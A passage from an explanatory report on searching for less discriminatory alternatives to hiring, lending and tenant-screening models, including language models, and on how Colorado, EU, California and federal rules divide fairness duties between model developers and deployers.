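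Black and colleagues say the duty would require a company to collect or infer applicants' race and sex, measure disparities before and after release, search for alternatives, record why it stopped searching, and have a procedure for adopting any it found. The company could not use money already spent on the old model as an excuse. It should make any investment that pays for itself, such as buying extra data that improve accuracy enough to cover their cost, and it should spend more when the disparity is larger.

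They also answer the objection that choosing a model by its results across racial groups is itself discrimination. In their view, a developer that compares the overall results of several models makes no decision about any individual because of race. This distinction is sound under existing case law, though it conflicts with the Office of Legal Counsel's view of race-neutral changes.

### What a court could accept as an LDA

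Anyone with hindsight can find a rule that would have worked better. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example, a rule that selects everyone who turned out well in the company's development data and everyone in the later data the court uses to measure disparity. As long as no two applicants are identical, the rule is perfectly accurate on the first data set and has no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for next year's applicants. A complex neural network can do something similar less visibly by memorizing past cases.

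Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which they did not use to build it, to check that it will work on new people. In a lawsuit, there may be no such data left. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) by its likely results on new people. A model qualifies if a court can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. This is fairly easy to judge when the alternative is a retrained version of the same kind of model. It is harder when a plaintiff proposes replacing a simple formula with a complex network, because the network may have fitted quirks in the old data.

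The court must also decide which data to use when comparing models. Suppose two models looked equally good before release and the employer picked one at random. Data from a year of real applicants then show that the other model would have had half the disparity. That is a good reason to switch models, but it is little evidence that the employer did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the employer's past conduct by what it could have known before release, and using all the data to decide what it should do next.

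Accuracy is hard to check even then, because an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired. If a new prompt would have chosen 80 applicants whom the old one rejected, nobody knows how those 80 would have performed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes a statistical test of whether an LDA exists, for regulators with limited data.

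A company might argue that it cannot reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues work out when that must be true. They measure a model's utility as

U = (share of good performers selected) − λ × (share of poor performers selected)

where λ represents how much the company minds selecting a poor performer. Suppose group 1 has a higher base rate than group 2. Then a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists if and only if the original model's utility is no higher than

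U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and poor performers, and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates.

If 500 applicants come from group A and 500 from group B, with base rates of 60% and 40%, and λ is 1, a perfect model selects 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, with a utility of 1. Rejecting 100 of group A's good performers would equalize the selection rates and lower the utility to 0.8, which is U*. A more typical model might select 80% of the good performers and 30% of the poor ones. Its utility is 0.5, well below U*, so the company could not claim that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. However, the theorem assumes full knowledge of who would do well, so although it proves that a better rule exists, it does not show that anyone could train a model to follow it.

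The least discriminatory model is also hard to compute. Laufer and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. But they also show that a company with full information could quickly get as close to the optimum as it liked. If courts ignore trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak defense.

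Researchers tested a simple search by training 10,000 models at a time on each of two public data sets, repeatedly drawing up to 100 of them, and keeping the one with the smallest disparity on held-out data. With a data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, choosing among 100 decision trees narrowed the gap in selection rates by about 4.5 percentage points on new data, without a statistically significant loss of utility. With random forests, which combine many decision trees and were more accurate to begin with, the gap narrowed by a point or less and utility rose slightly. On a small German credit data set, the search made no significant difference.

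The model they kept often did not have the smallest disparity on new data. Among the random forests, it did so only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that turns out to be less discriminatory, and a court should not treat that alone as proof of wrongdoing.

### How far a search should go

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The set grows very quickly as the tolerance increases, so a company that can accept slightly less accuracy has many more alternatives. But with enough data, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best by the full tolerance, so the company should expect to lose that much accuracy. In two of the paper's three data sets, one about credit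 and one about health, at least one model removed the gap in selection rates while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In the third, about income, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points.

These figures show the most that a search could achieve, because the Rashomon set here includes every pattern of yes-or-no decisions, even those that no normal training method would produce. Dai and colleagues also found the fairest models by changing decisions according to people's group, which section 703(l) probably forbids for employment tests. A legally safer method is to train many models without using group membership and compare their disparities afterward. This method gave mixed results, but on the credit data it could have cut the gap by 46% at a tolerance of 2 points.

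A company also needs a rule for when to stop searching, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The company first sets the cost of training one more model and the value it places on reducing the disparity by one unit. After each new model, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from another. The company stops when that limit falls below the cost divided by the value, and it can show the calculation to a court. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, the gains shrank to hundredths of a percent per extra model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than ten.

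Such a certificate covers only one way of producing models. A lender that has retrained the same kind of model 60 times still doesn't know whether another kind would do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one family of models "vertical" and recommends comparing families as well.

The plaintiff's position is much harder. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical plaintiff challenging a hiring tool made from large language and video models. She cannot afford to train a rival model. The employer refuses to share its training data or the model, calling both trade secrets, and the judge agrees. Older methods for mapping the possible alternatives work for simple tabular data but not for free text and video.

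Cen and colleagues propose a way for her to show that a better model exists without building it. She would train as few as seven small models, each with a different balance between accuracy and equal selection rates. She would use their results to fit a formula for the best achievable combinations of the two, called the frontier, and extrapolate it to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model is far from the frontier, the employer could have reduced the disparity without losing accuracy. She would need only test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

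The method has so far worked on synthetic data describing 10,000 artificial people with 20 numbers each. It also assumes the employer trained its model to predict the outcome in dispute. An employer that prompts a general language model has not done that, so extrapolating to the model's size would mean little. The small models could still help the plaintiff, because one of them might itself be an adequate alternative.

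### The Upstart search

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and that the difference was statistically and practically significant. The monitor then looked for alternatives by trying different subsets of the model's input variables and different training settings. It found several models with smaller disparities, even though it varied only two of the many choices involved in building a model.

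The dispute was about whether those models were accurate enough. Upstart's main performance measure combined the risks that a borrower would default or repay early. Because the measure was estimated from limited data, it had a margin of error, which the monitor called the Uncertainty Interval. The monitor argued that an alternative whose performance fell inside this interval reasonably served the same purpose as the model Upstart had already accepted. Upstart replied that this approach would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy and declined to adopt it. The search took most of two years, Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement, and the two sides ended at an impasse.

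Both positions have some merit. Suppose a lender expects to lose 5.0% of the money it lends, with an interval from 4.8% to 5.2%. An alternative with expected losses of 5.1% falls inside that interval, so the lender can't be confident that it is worse. But the best estimate is still that the alternative would cost $1 million more on $1 billion of loans.

The interval is an awkward legal standard because its width depends on how much data the lender has. A lender with 100 times as much data would have an interval about a tenth as wide, and could reject alternatives that a small lender would have to accept. Letting each company set its own tolerance for lost accuracy would be worse, since many would choose zero. A better guide might be the loss a company accepts when discrimination is not at issue. A lender that accepted the same loss to save money on data would struggle to argue that it is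 unacceptable when the aim is to reduce discrimination.

Regulators have not settled how much effectiveness or money a company must give up to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In its 2013 housing rule, HUD refused to require that an alternative be equally effective. In 2020, as Hays and colleagues note, it said that companies need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. HUD now proposes to delete the rule. Under Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel would require an alternative to be equally effective, including in cost.

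A company's later conduct can show that an alternative was practical. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the scoring changes that SafeRent accepted in its settlement as compelling evidence that a less harmful design was feasible. The changes are good evidence that SafeRent could run such a product, but weaker evidence that the product predicts reliable tenants equally well.

### Where an alternative to a language model could be found

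In the Upstart case, one company controlled the whole model and knew what it was for. With a foundation model, several companies make choices that affect the disparity. The table lists where one of them could try an alternative.

| What could change | Who controls it | Cost of trying one alternative | Who has the data to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Developer | A new training run, often many millions of dollars | Nobody before release; deployers later |
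| Post-training | Developer | Much less than pretraining, plus new tests of every important use | Deployers, for real applicants |
| Choice of model | Vendor or deployer | The price of running past applicants through another model | Deployer |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor or deployer, sometimes through the developer's service | Usually modest, but it requires examples with known outcomes | Deployer |
| Prompt | Vendor or deployer | A few dollars | Deployer |
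| Threshold | Deployer | No computing, but a lower cutoff means more interviews | Deployer |
| Human review | Deployer | Staff time | Deployer |

Developers have the least information about the most expensive alternatives. If one pretraining run costs $100 million, retraining 60 models, as Hays and colleagues did in their experiments, would cost $6 billion. A court is unlikely to call that a reasonable search. A developer can still compare versions of its pretraining data by training much smaller models on them, though the results may not carry over to the large model.

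Post-training is a more realistic place for a developer to search if a correction works in many uses, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Llama 3 8B, how much to offer the seller of various products, and changed only the seller's name. On average, the suggested prices were 0.59 standard deviations lower for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. The researchers then switched off neurons that strongly influenced the answers for Black-sounding names but not for white-sounding ones.

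When Ma and colleagues identified the neurons using the same question they were testing, the gap almost disappeared. It fell to 0.20 when they used questions about other products, and only to 0.37 when they used different situations, such as financial decisions or hiring a tax preparer. They conclude that racial bias in the model is partly general and partly specific to a context. Karvonen and Marks, using a different method, had more success carrying a correction over from simple scenarios to résumés, so Ma and colleagues' technique may partly explain their weaker results across situations.

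Ma and colleagues infer that the law should place responsibility on deployers, because they know the context. But a deployer can switch off neurons only if it has access to the model's internals, and customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't have that access.

Choosing another model requires no such access. Gao and colleagues found racial gaps of different sizes and directions in different models, so an employer could change the gap considerably just by switching models. But in the simulation by Zollo and colleagues, an employer that compared only the quality of the résumé summaries could have picked Llama 2 and claimed that no LDA was available, although Gemma 2 had a smaller gap in interview rates.

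A specialized model may also be a less discriminatory alternative to a general one. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with Match Score, a product made for hiring. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was about 0.81 with the best language model and 0.96 with Match Score, which was also the most accurate. The authors appear to work for the company that sells Match Score, so an employer should look for an independent comparison before relying on these figures.

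No published study appears to have run a full search for less discriminatory alternatives on language models using real applicants and their later job performance. The search methods for ordinary models apply most directly to fine-tuning. A vendor with enough records could fine-tune a model many times with different random seeds or samples, discard the versions that predict performance less well, and compare the disparities of the rest.

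Searching for a better prompt is much cheaper. If each résumé and its instructions take up 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text developers charge for) and a million tokens cost $3, the employer in the résumé example can try a new prompt on all 1,000 applicants for $6. Trying 20 prompts would cost $120, so it would be hard to defend trying none. But the prompt that does best may have done so by chance. Suppose the employer tries 20 prompts, each on a separate batch of 1,000 applicants, and all have the same true gap of 20 percentage points. Chance alone would make the best prompt's gap look nearly 6 points smaller than average. The employer should therefore test that prompt again on new applicants before relying on it.

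The employer can change the threshold without a new model. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, interviewing 600 applicants instead of 400 would mean selecting 350 from group A and 250 from group B, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.71. To avoid the 200 extra interviews, the employer could choose 400 of those 600 at random. This would give the same ratio on average, but it would ignore any information in the scores about differences among the 600.

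Human review is slower but still feasible. If recruiters spend ten minutes on each of the 200 applicants closest to the cutoff, the review takes about 33 hours. Their review would help only if their decisions were less discriminatory than the model's and at least as good at identifying strong candidates, so the employer would have to evaluate those decisions too.

### When two models trade places

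Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, X and Y, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. An employer would use either one to choose 400 of 1,000 applicants to interview, and a landlord would use either one to choose 400 of 1,000 prospective tenants. Each pool has 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. X and Y are equally accurate at predicting job performance and at predicting whether tenants will pay their rent.

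| Use | Checkpoint | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | X | 235 | 165 | 0.70 |
| Hiring | Y | 220 | 180 | 0.82 |
| Tenant screening | X | 216 | 184 | 0.85 |
| Tenant screening | Y | 230 | 170 | 0.74 |

If the employer uses checkpoint X, a rejected applicant from group B can point to Y as an LDA, and if the landlord uses Y, a rejected tenant from group B can point to X. Neither checkpoint is less discriminatory in general, so a plaintiff could not say which one the developer should have released.

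Averaging the ratios would not resolve this. The simple averages are almost equal, at 0.775 for X and 0.78 for Y, and weighted averages would depend on the developer's mix of customers. If nine out of ten decisions were about tenants, the weighted averages would be about 0.84 for X and 0.75 for Y. Averaging would also be unfair to the people affected. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court did not let an employer offset an unfair exam with later promotions in the same process, and there is even less reason to offset lost interviews with apartments for other people.

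The same problem can arise within hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines pymetrics, a vendor whose recommendations influenced hiring for many positions at many employers, and argues that adverse impact should be analyzed separately for each position. A vendor that chose the algorithm with the lowest total adverse impact across its clients could therefore leave some of them with more adverse impact than necessary.

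The developer has to choose between X and Y only if it releases a single model. If it offered both, the employer could use Y and the landlord could use X. The developer could also train a small add-on for each use and leave the main model unchanged. That costs money to maintain and works only for uses that the developer or its customers have tested, but it avoids making one group of applicants worse off to help another.

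### What a developer could still search for

A developer could search for a less discriminatory alternative across foreseeable uses. Comparing ten checkpoints in 20 common uses, with 1,000 test cases per use, would cost about $1,200 at the same token price. Obtaining realistic applicants and reliable outcomes for 20 different decisions would cost more. Without those outcomes, the developer could compare selection rates but not accuracy. Even with good data, different checkpoints would often be better in different uses, as with X and Y.

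Sometimes it would not. Suppose a third checkpoint, Z, is as accurate as X in both uses and has impact ratios of 0.80 in hiring and 0.88 in tenant screening. A developer that was about to release X could switch to Z and reduce the disparity in both, without having to decide whether jobs matter more than homes. It would need a good reason to refuse. (Y would still be better for the employer, so the developer's search does not replace the employer's.)

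Such a checkpoint is more likely to exist when disparities in different uses move together. If each alternative had an independent 50% chance of beating the current model in each use, one in four would beat it in both of two uses, but only about one in 1,000 would beat it in all of ten. With 60 alternatives, the chance of finding one that beat it in all ten would be only about 6%. Disparities in related uses, such as ranking nurses and ranking care assistants, probably move together, which would improve the odds. But Z could still be worse than X in a use that nobody tested, or at an unrelated task such as writing code.

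A developer could also help its customers search for alternatives. It could keep several versions available, leave each unchanged long enough for an employer to validate it, return numerical scores instead of only a yes or no, and offer fine-tuning. For corrections like those of Ma and colleagues, it would have to give customers the model's weights or make the corrections for them. The developer could meet these duties without knowing every use in advance, and customers could then no longer claim that they had no way to look for an alternative.

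But tools alone would not help an employer with too few performance records to learn whether its prompts are equally good at identifying strong workers. The duty that Black and colleagues propose would suit a vendor with many such customers, because the vendor builds a predictive product for employment and knows what it should predict. If its contracts let it pool these customers' records, the vendor could run one search for each family of jobs. An employer that prompts the developer's model directly has no such vendor, so it would need the developer or a group of similar employers to organize the search.

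## How do current statutes divide fairness duties between developers and deployers?

Discrimination law mostly addresses whoever makes a decision, so the developer of a general model has few clear duties under it. Some governments have therefore added developer duties to their AI laws. Colorado did so in 2024, then replaced the law before enforcing it. The European Union has one set of duties for general models and another for products that help make decisions such as hiring. The US federal government imposes a different kind of duty, requiring the language models it buys to be politically neutral.

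### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as one about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Developers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered disparate impact, but only where another law already prohibited it.

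A developer had to guard against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, but only those arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses", which did not include uses that were only foreseeable. A developer that sold a model for hiring had to guard against foreseeable discrimination against applicants, while one that merely expected somebody to use its model for hiring had no clear duty of care.

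The documentation duties were broader. The developer had to describe the system's reasonably foreseeable uses, how it had evaluated the system for discrimination before release, and what it had done to reduce the risk. If it later discovered that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

Deployers owed reasonable care too. They had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and offer rejected people an appeal. The developer's documents were meant to give the deployer the information it needed for its assessment. This division makes sense for a vendor and its clients, since the vendor knows how its product works and the client knows its applicants.

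The Act suited general-purpose models less well. It exempted technology that answers questions in natural language if the developer's policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but the exemption ended if the technology became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer could therefore turn a chatbot into a high-risk system by using it to rank applicants, even if the developer did nothing.

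### A duty to document instead

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's earlier law and drops its duty of care for both developers and deployers, along with its yearly impact assessments. The bill applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

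| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for intended and contracted uses | None of its own; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Uses the developer must describe | Reasonably foreseeable uses, and known harmful ones | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
| Risks it must disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
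| Bias testing | Describe how it evaluated the system | No requirement |
| After release | Report discrimination it discovers | Notify deployers of material updates |

The change from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks to "known" risks weakens the incentive to test. Suppose one developer tests its résumé-ranking product on realistic applicants and finds an impact ratio of 0.6, and a competitor runs no such test. The first developer has a known risk to disclose to every customer, while the competitor can truthfully disclose nothing and its product may look safer. Customers could insist on test results before they buy, but the Act does not entitle them to any.

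The duty to announce updates covers new versions and changes to model parameters or default settings that the developer should know are likely to affect the product's performance in its intended use. This helps an employer that has validated a screen on one version of a model and needs to know when that version changes. The developer must also keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, which could help a plaintiff reconstruct a ranking.

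The deployer's duties mostly concern the person affected. It must give notice that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the technology's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

An employer that uses a language model could find these explanations difficult to give. The August 11 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would put a deployer in breach if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the technology's influence on an adverse decision. Sending the applicant the model's own explanation, even a plausible one, would not necessarily satisfy such a rule, because Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanation can leave out the race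 or gender cue that changed its decision.

### When a model materially influences a decision

Most of these duties depend on whether a technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the Act, this means that its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

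In the résumé example, the employer interviews the 400 applicants with the highest scores, so the model clearly meets this test. The model would probably still meet the test if recruiters read all 1,000 résumés and gave the scores some weight.

The Act, however, excludes using the technology to summarize or organize information for human review, as long as it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. If the employer asked the model only for a half-page summary of each résumé, the Act would probably not apply. Summaries can still create a disparity, as they did in Zollo and colleagues' hiring simulation. The employer would remain liable under ordinary discrimination law, but the developer would not have to document anything.

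### How the 2026 Act treats a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a technology is "covered" if someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, and developers include anyone who makes a covered technology commercially available. On a literal reading, a company that sells access to a general model becomes a developer when its first Colorado customer uses the model to rank applicants.

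Several other provisions remove most of the consequences. The disclosure duties apply only if the developer marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to materially influence such decisions. The maker of a model built into another company's product is not a developer if the maker had no actual knowledge of the integration. An earlier developer is no longer covered if an unaffiliated company modifies the technology in a way that changes its intended use.

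A chatbot is also excluded if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. The text refers to intention or configuration "by a person", without specifying the developer. If that includes an employer, the exclusion no longer applies when the employer sets up the chatbot to rank applicants, which is when the developer would most want it. The exclusion also covers only technology that communicates with consumers (a term that includes job applicants), so it may not cover a model that receives résumés from an employer through a programming interface.

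Even without this exclusion, the developer of a general model can avoid the disclosure duties by not selling or configuring the model for such decisions. It need not check whether customers obey its terms. In effect, Colorado holds developers responsible for the uses they promote but not for others they could foresee. This rule is clear to developers, but if two companies don't promote their models for hiring, they have the same duties even when thousands of recruiters use one model and none use the other.

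Promotion can take less obvious forms than an advertisement. A developer might publish a sample prompt for ranking résumés in its technical guides, or have its engineers help a large customer build a tool for screening applicants. A plaintiff or the attorney general could argue that the sample prompt is marketing and that the engineers' help is configuration.

A vendor that builds a screening product on the model has promoted a use, so it owes its customers documents. The department's August draft would also require such a "midstream developer" to get documents from the developers whose technology it built on and pass them along. One of the draft's examples is an application that integrates other companies' language models. But a model developer that never promoted its model for such decisions may not have had to write any documents. If none exist, the vendor would have to find out for itself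 how the model treats different groups of applicants.

### Sharing fault in a discrimination suit

Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation and disclosure duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it before he sues. The legislature funded the equivalent of 0.4 additional employees for the Act's first year.

The Act also provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a private discrimination suit under other state laws when a covered technology materially influenced the decision. It requires the court to divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility.

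Suppose a rejected applicant proves unlawful discrimination and $100,000 in damages. The court finds the employer 70% at fault because it never checked its selection rates, and the developer 30% at fault because it sold a ranking template it knew was biased. The employer would owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. Under joint liability, the applicant could collect the whole amount from either one. The Act preserves any joint liability that existing law allows but does not create it, so if the developer could not pay, the applicant might recover only $70,000.

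It is unclear whether this section makes developers liable or only divides liability they already had. The phrase "under this section" suggests a new liability, but the Act states twice that it creates no new private right to sue. If courts decide that the section only divides existing liability, the applicant would first have to show that an existing law covers the developer, for example because it aided the employer's discrimination or acted as the employer's agent.

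On either reading, a developer is liable in such a suit only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the employer in the résumé example had prompted a general model that nobody had sold for hiring, the developer would have a good defense. "Intended" is the most arguable of these terms. A developer that never mentioned hiring in public but set internal targets for sales to recruitment agencies would have trouble denying that it intended that use.

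Software suppliers often require customers to cover the supplier's legal losses. The Act also voids any contract clause that shifts a company's liability for its own part in discrimination to the other party. However, a developer that met its documentation duties can still enforce such a clause if the customer used the technology in a way the developer had not intended or promoted. This gives developers a reason to state their intended uses narrowly.

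### The rules, the xAI suit and the objections

The 2024 Act had been due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In April xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, challenged it in federal court. The court stayed enforcement on April 27 at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot now that the legislature has removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination, which were at the core of the suit. It also notes that a presidential order creating a Justice Department task force against state AI laws had singled out the 2024 Act as excessive.

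The new Act does not take effect until January, so the old one appears to have formally remained law in the second half of 2026. This made little practical difference, since Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

Before January 1, 2027, Colorado Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules on explanations and on the rights to correction and human review, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. His office published a first draft on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, and held a public hearing on October 26. It does not appear to have published final rules by early December.

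Businesses' most convincing objection is that they need more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties under them. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber replies that such a statement does not bind the office and that nobody has defined those words. Other business groups said at the hearing that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

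Businesses also want a higher threshold for material influence. The trade association CCIA (2026) contrasts Colorado's test with California's, which requires a technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The Chamber wants to narrow the interim draft's presumption about when technology materially influences a decision so that it matches the statute. Weiser can clarify the threshold with presumptions and examples, but adopting California's test would be hard to reconcile with Colorado's statute, which covers any factor that is more than trivial.

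Consumer groups, by contrast, want stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for them, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. But the rules cannot restore the duty of care, the largest protection these groups lost, because only the legislature can do that.

### The EU's separate duties for models and systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system. A model such as GPT or Claude becomes part of a system when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as an interface. The model's developer has duties regardless of how customers use it, but the Act's main duties on discrimination fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its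 own name. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or score people's credit.

Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, including the people it will be used on and the setting where customers will use it. The provider may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. These rules depend on the system having an intended purpose. A provider that sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants in Poland can check whether its data represent those applicants, but the developer of a general model has no such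 group to compare its data with.

A vendor that builds its product on someone else's model has trouble meeting Article 10 because it has never seen the pretraining data. If developing a system does not involve training a model, the article's data duties apply only to the test data. It is debatable whether this covers a vendor that trains nothing itself but uses a model another company trained. In practice, such a vendor has to rely on testing. Where appropriate, it must also tell its customers how the system performs for the specific groups on which they will use it.

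Under Article 25, a company further down the chain becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule explicitly includes general-purpose systems. A Dublin employer that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties on data, documentation, testing and human oversight that few employers could meet alone. An employer that bought a finished screening product would have only a deployer's lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. The Act thus encourages employers to buy a product made for hiring.

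The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the new one and give it the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. A supplier whose model is a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access it will supply. Free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models.

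### What the EU requires of the model itself

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Unlike in Colorado, this duty applies even if the developer doesn't promote the model for any particular use. Models released under a free and open-source license are mostly exempt, unless they are among the most powerful.

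However, very little of this information has to be about bias. The Act has one list of documents for the EU's AI Office, which can request them, and another for companies that build on the model. The first list includes the methods the developer used to detect identifiable biases in its data, where applicable. The second includes the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it, but not those methods. A vendor of hiring software may therefore have to negotiate with the developer for the information most relevant to Article 10.

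Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include serious harm to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so these developers might seem obliged to test for discrimination.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, weakens this duty. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions non-discrimination only among the examples to consider when identifying other systemic risks. A developer can consider discrimination, conclude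 that it is not a systemic risk for its model, and assess it no further.

There is a reasonable argument for not treating hiring bias as a systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, and hiring bias does not depend on those. Gao and colleagues found a clear gap in favor of white-sounding names only in their oldest model, so a threshold based on computing power would select the wrong models. On the other hand, one model that thousands of employers use can spread the same disparity through a whole labor market, which is the kind of harm "systemic" ordinarily describes.

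The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on high-risk systems were originally due on August 2, 2026. Under an agreement the European Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So in December 2026, developers already have to supply documents for vendors' bias work, but the AI Act does not yet require vendors to do that work. In the meantime, European law on indirect discrimination applies to employers.

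### California

California regulates automated decisions through its employment law and its privacy law. The employment regulations took effect on October 1, 2025 and apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, even if they use an automated system to do it. This codifies much of what courts had decided about vendors. A court may consider whether a defendant tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the defendant did about the results. A plaintiff can therefore cite a company's failure to test, an argument that Colorado's 2026 Act does not provide.

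California's privacy rules on automated decisions require compliance from January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two laws' thresholds "vastly different". California's rules cover only businesses subject to its privacy law, and only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The employer in the résumé example is covered if it automatically invites the top 400. If a recruiter who understands the scores reviews each one alongside the résumé and can change the result, the employer is probably not covered in California but is still covered in Colorado.

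A covered business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. An employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess how well they could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception safely, the employer needs the same kind of evidence it would need in a disparate impact case. A business that supplies the technology to another business for such decisions must share any facts it has that the recipient needs for its own risk assessment. As in Colorado, this duty applies only if the supplier provides the technology for a particular kind of decision.

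### The federal government's "unbiased" language models

One American policy does impose a duty of neutrality that doesn't depend on what decisions a model is used for. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

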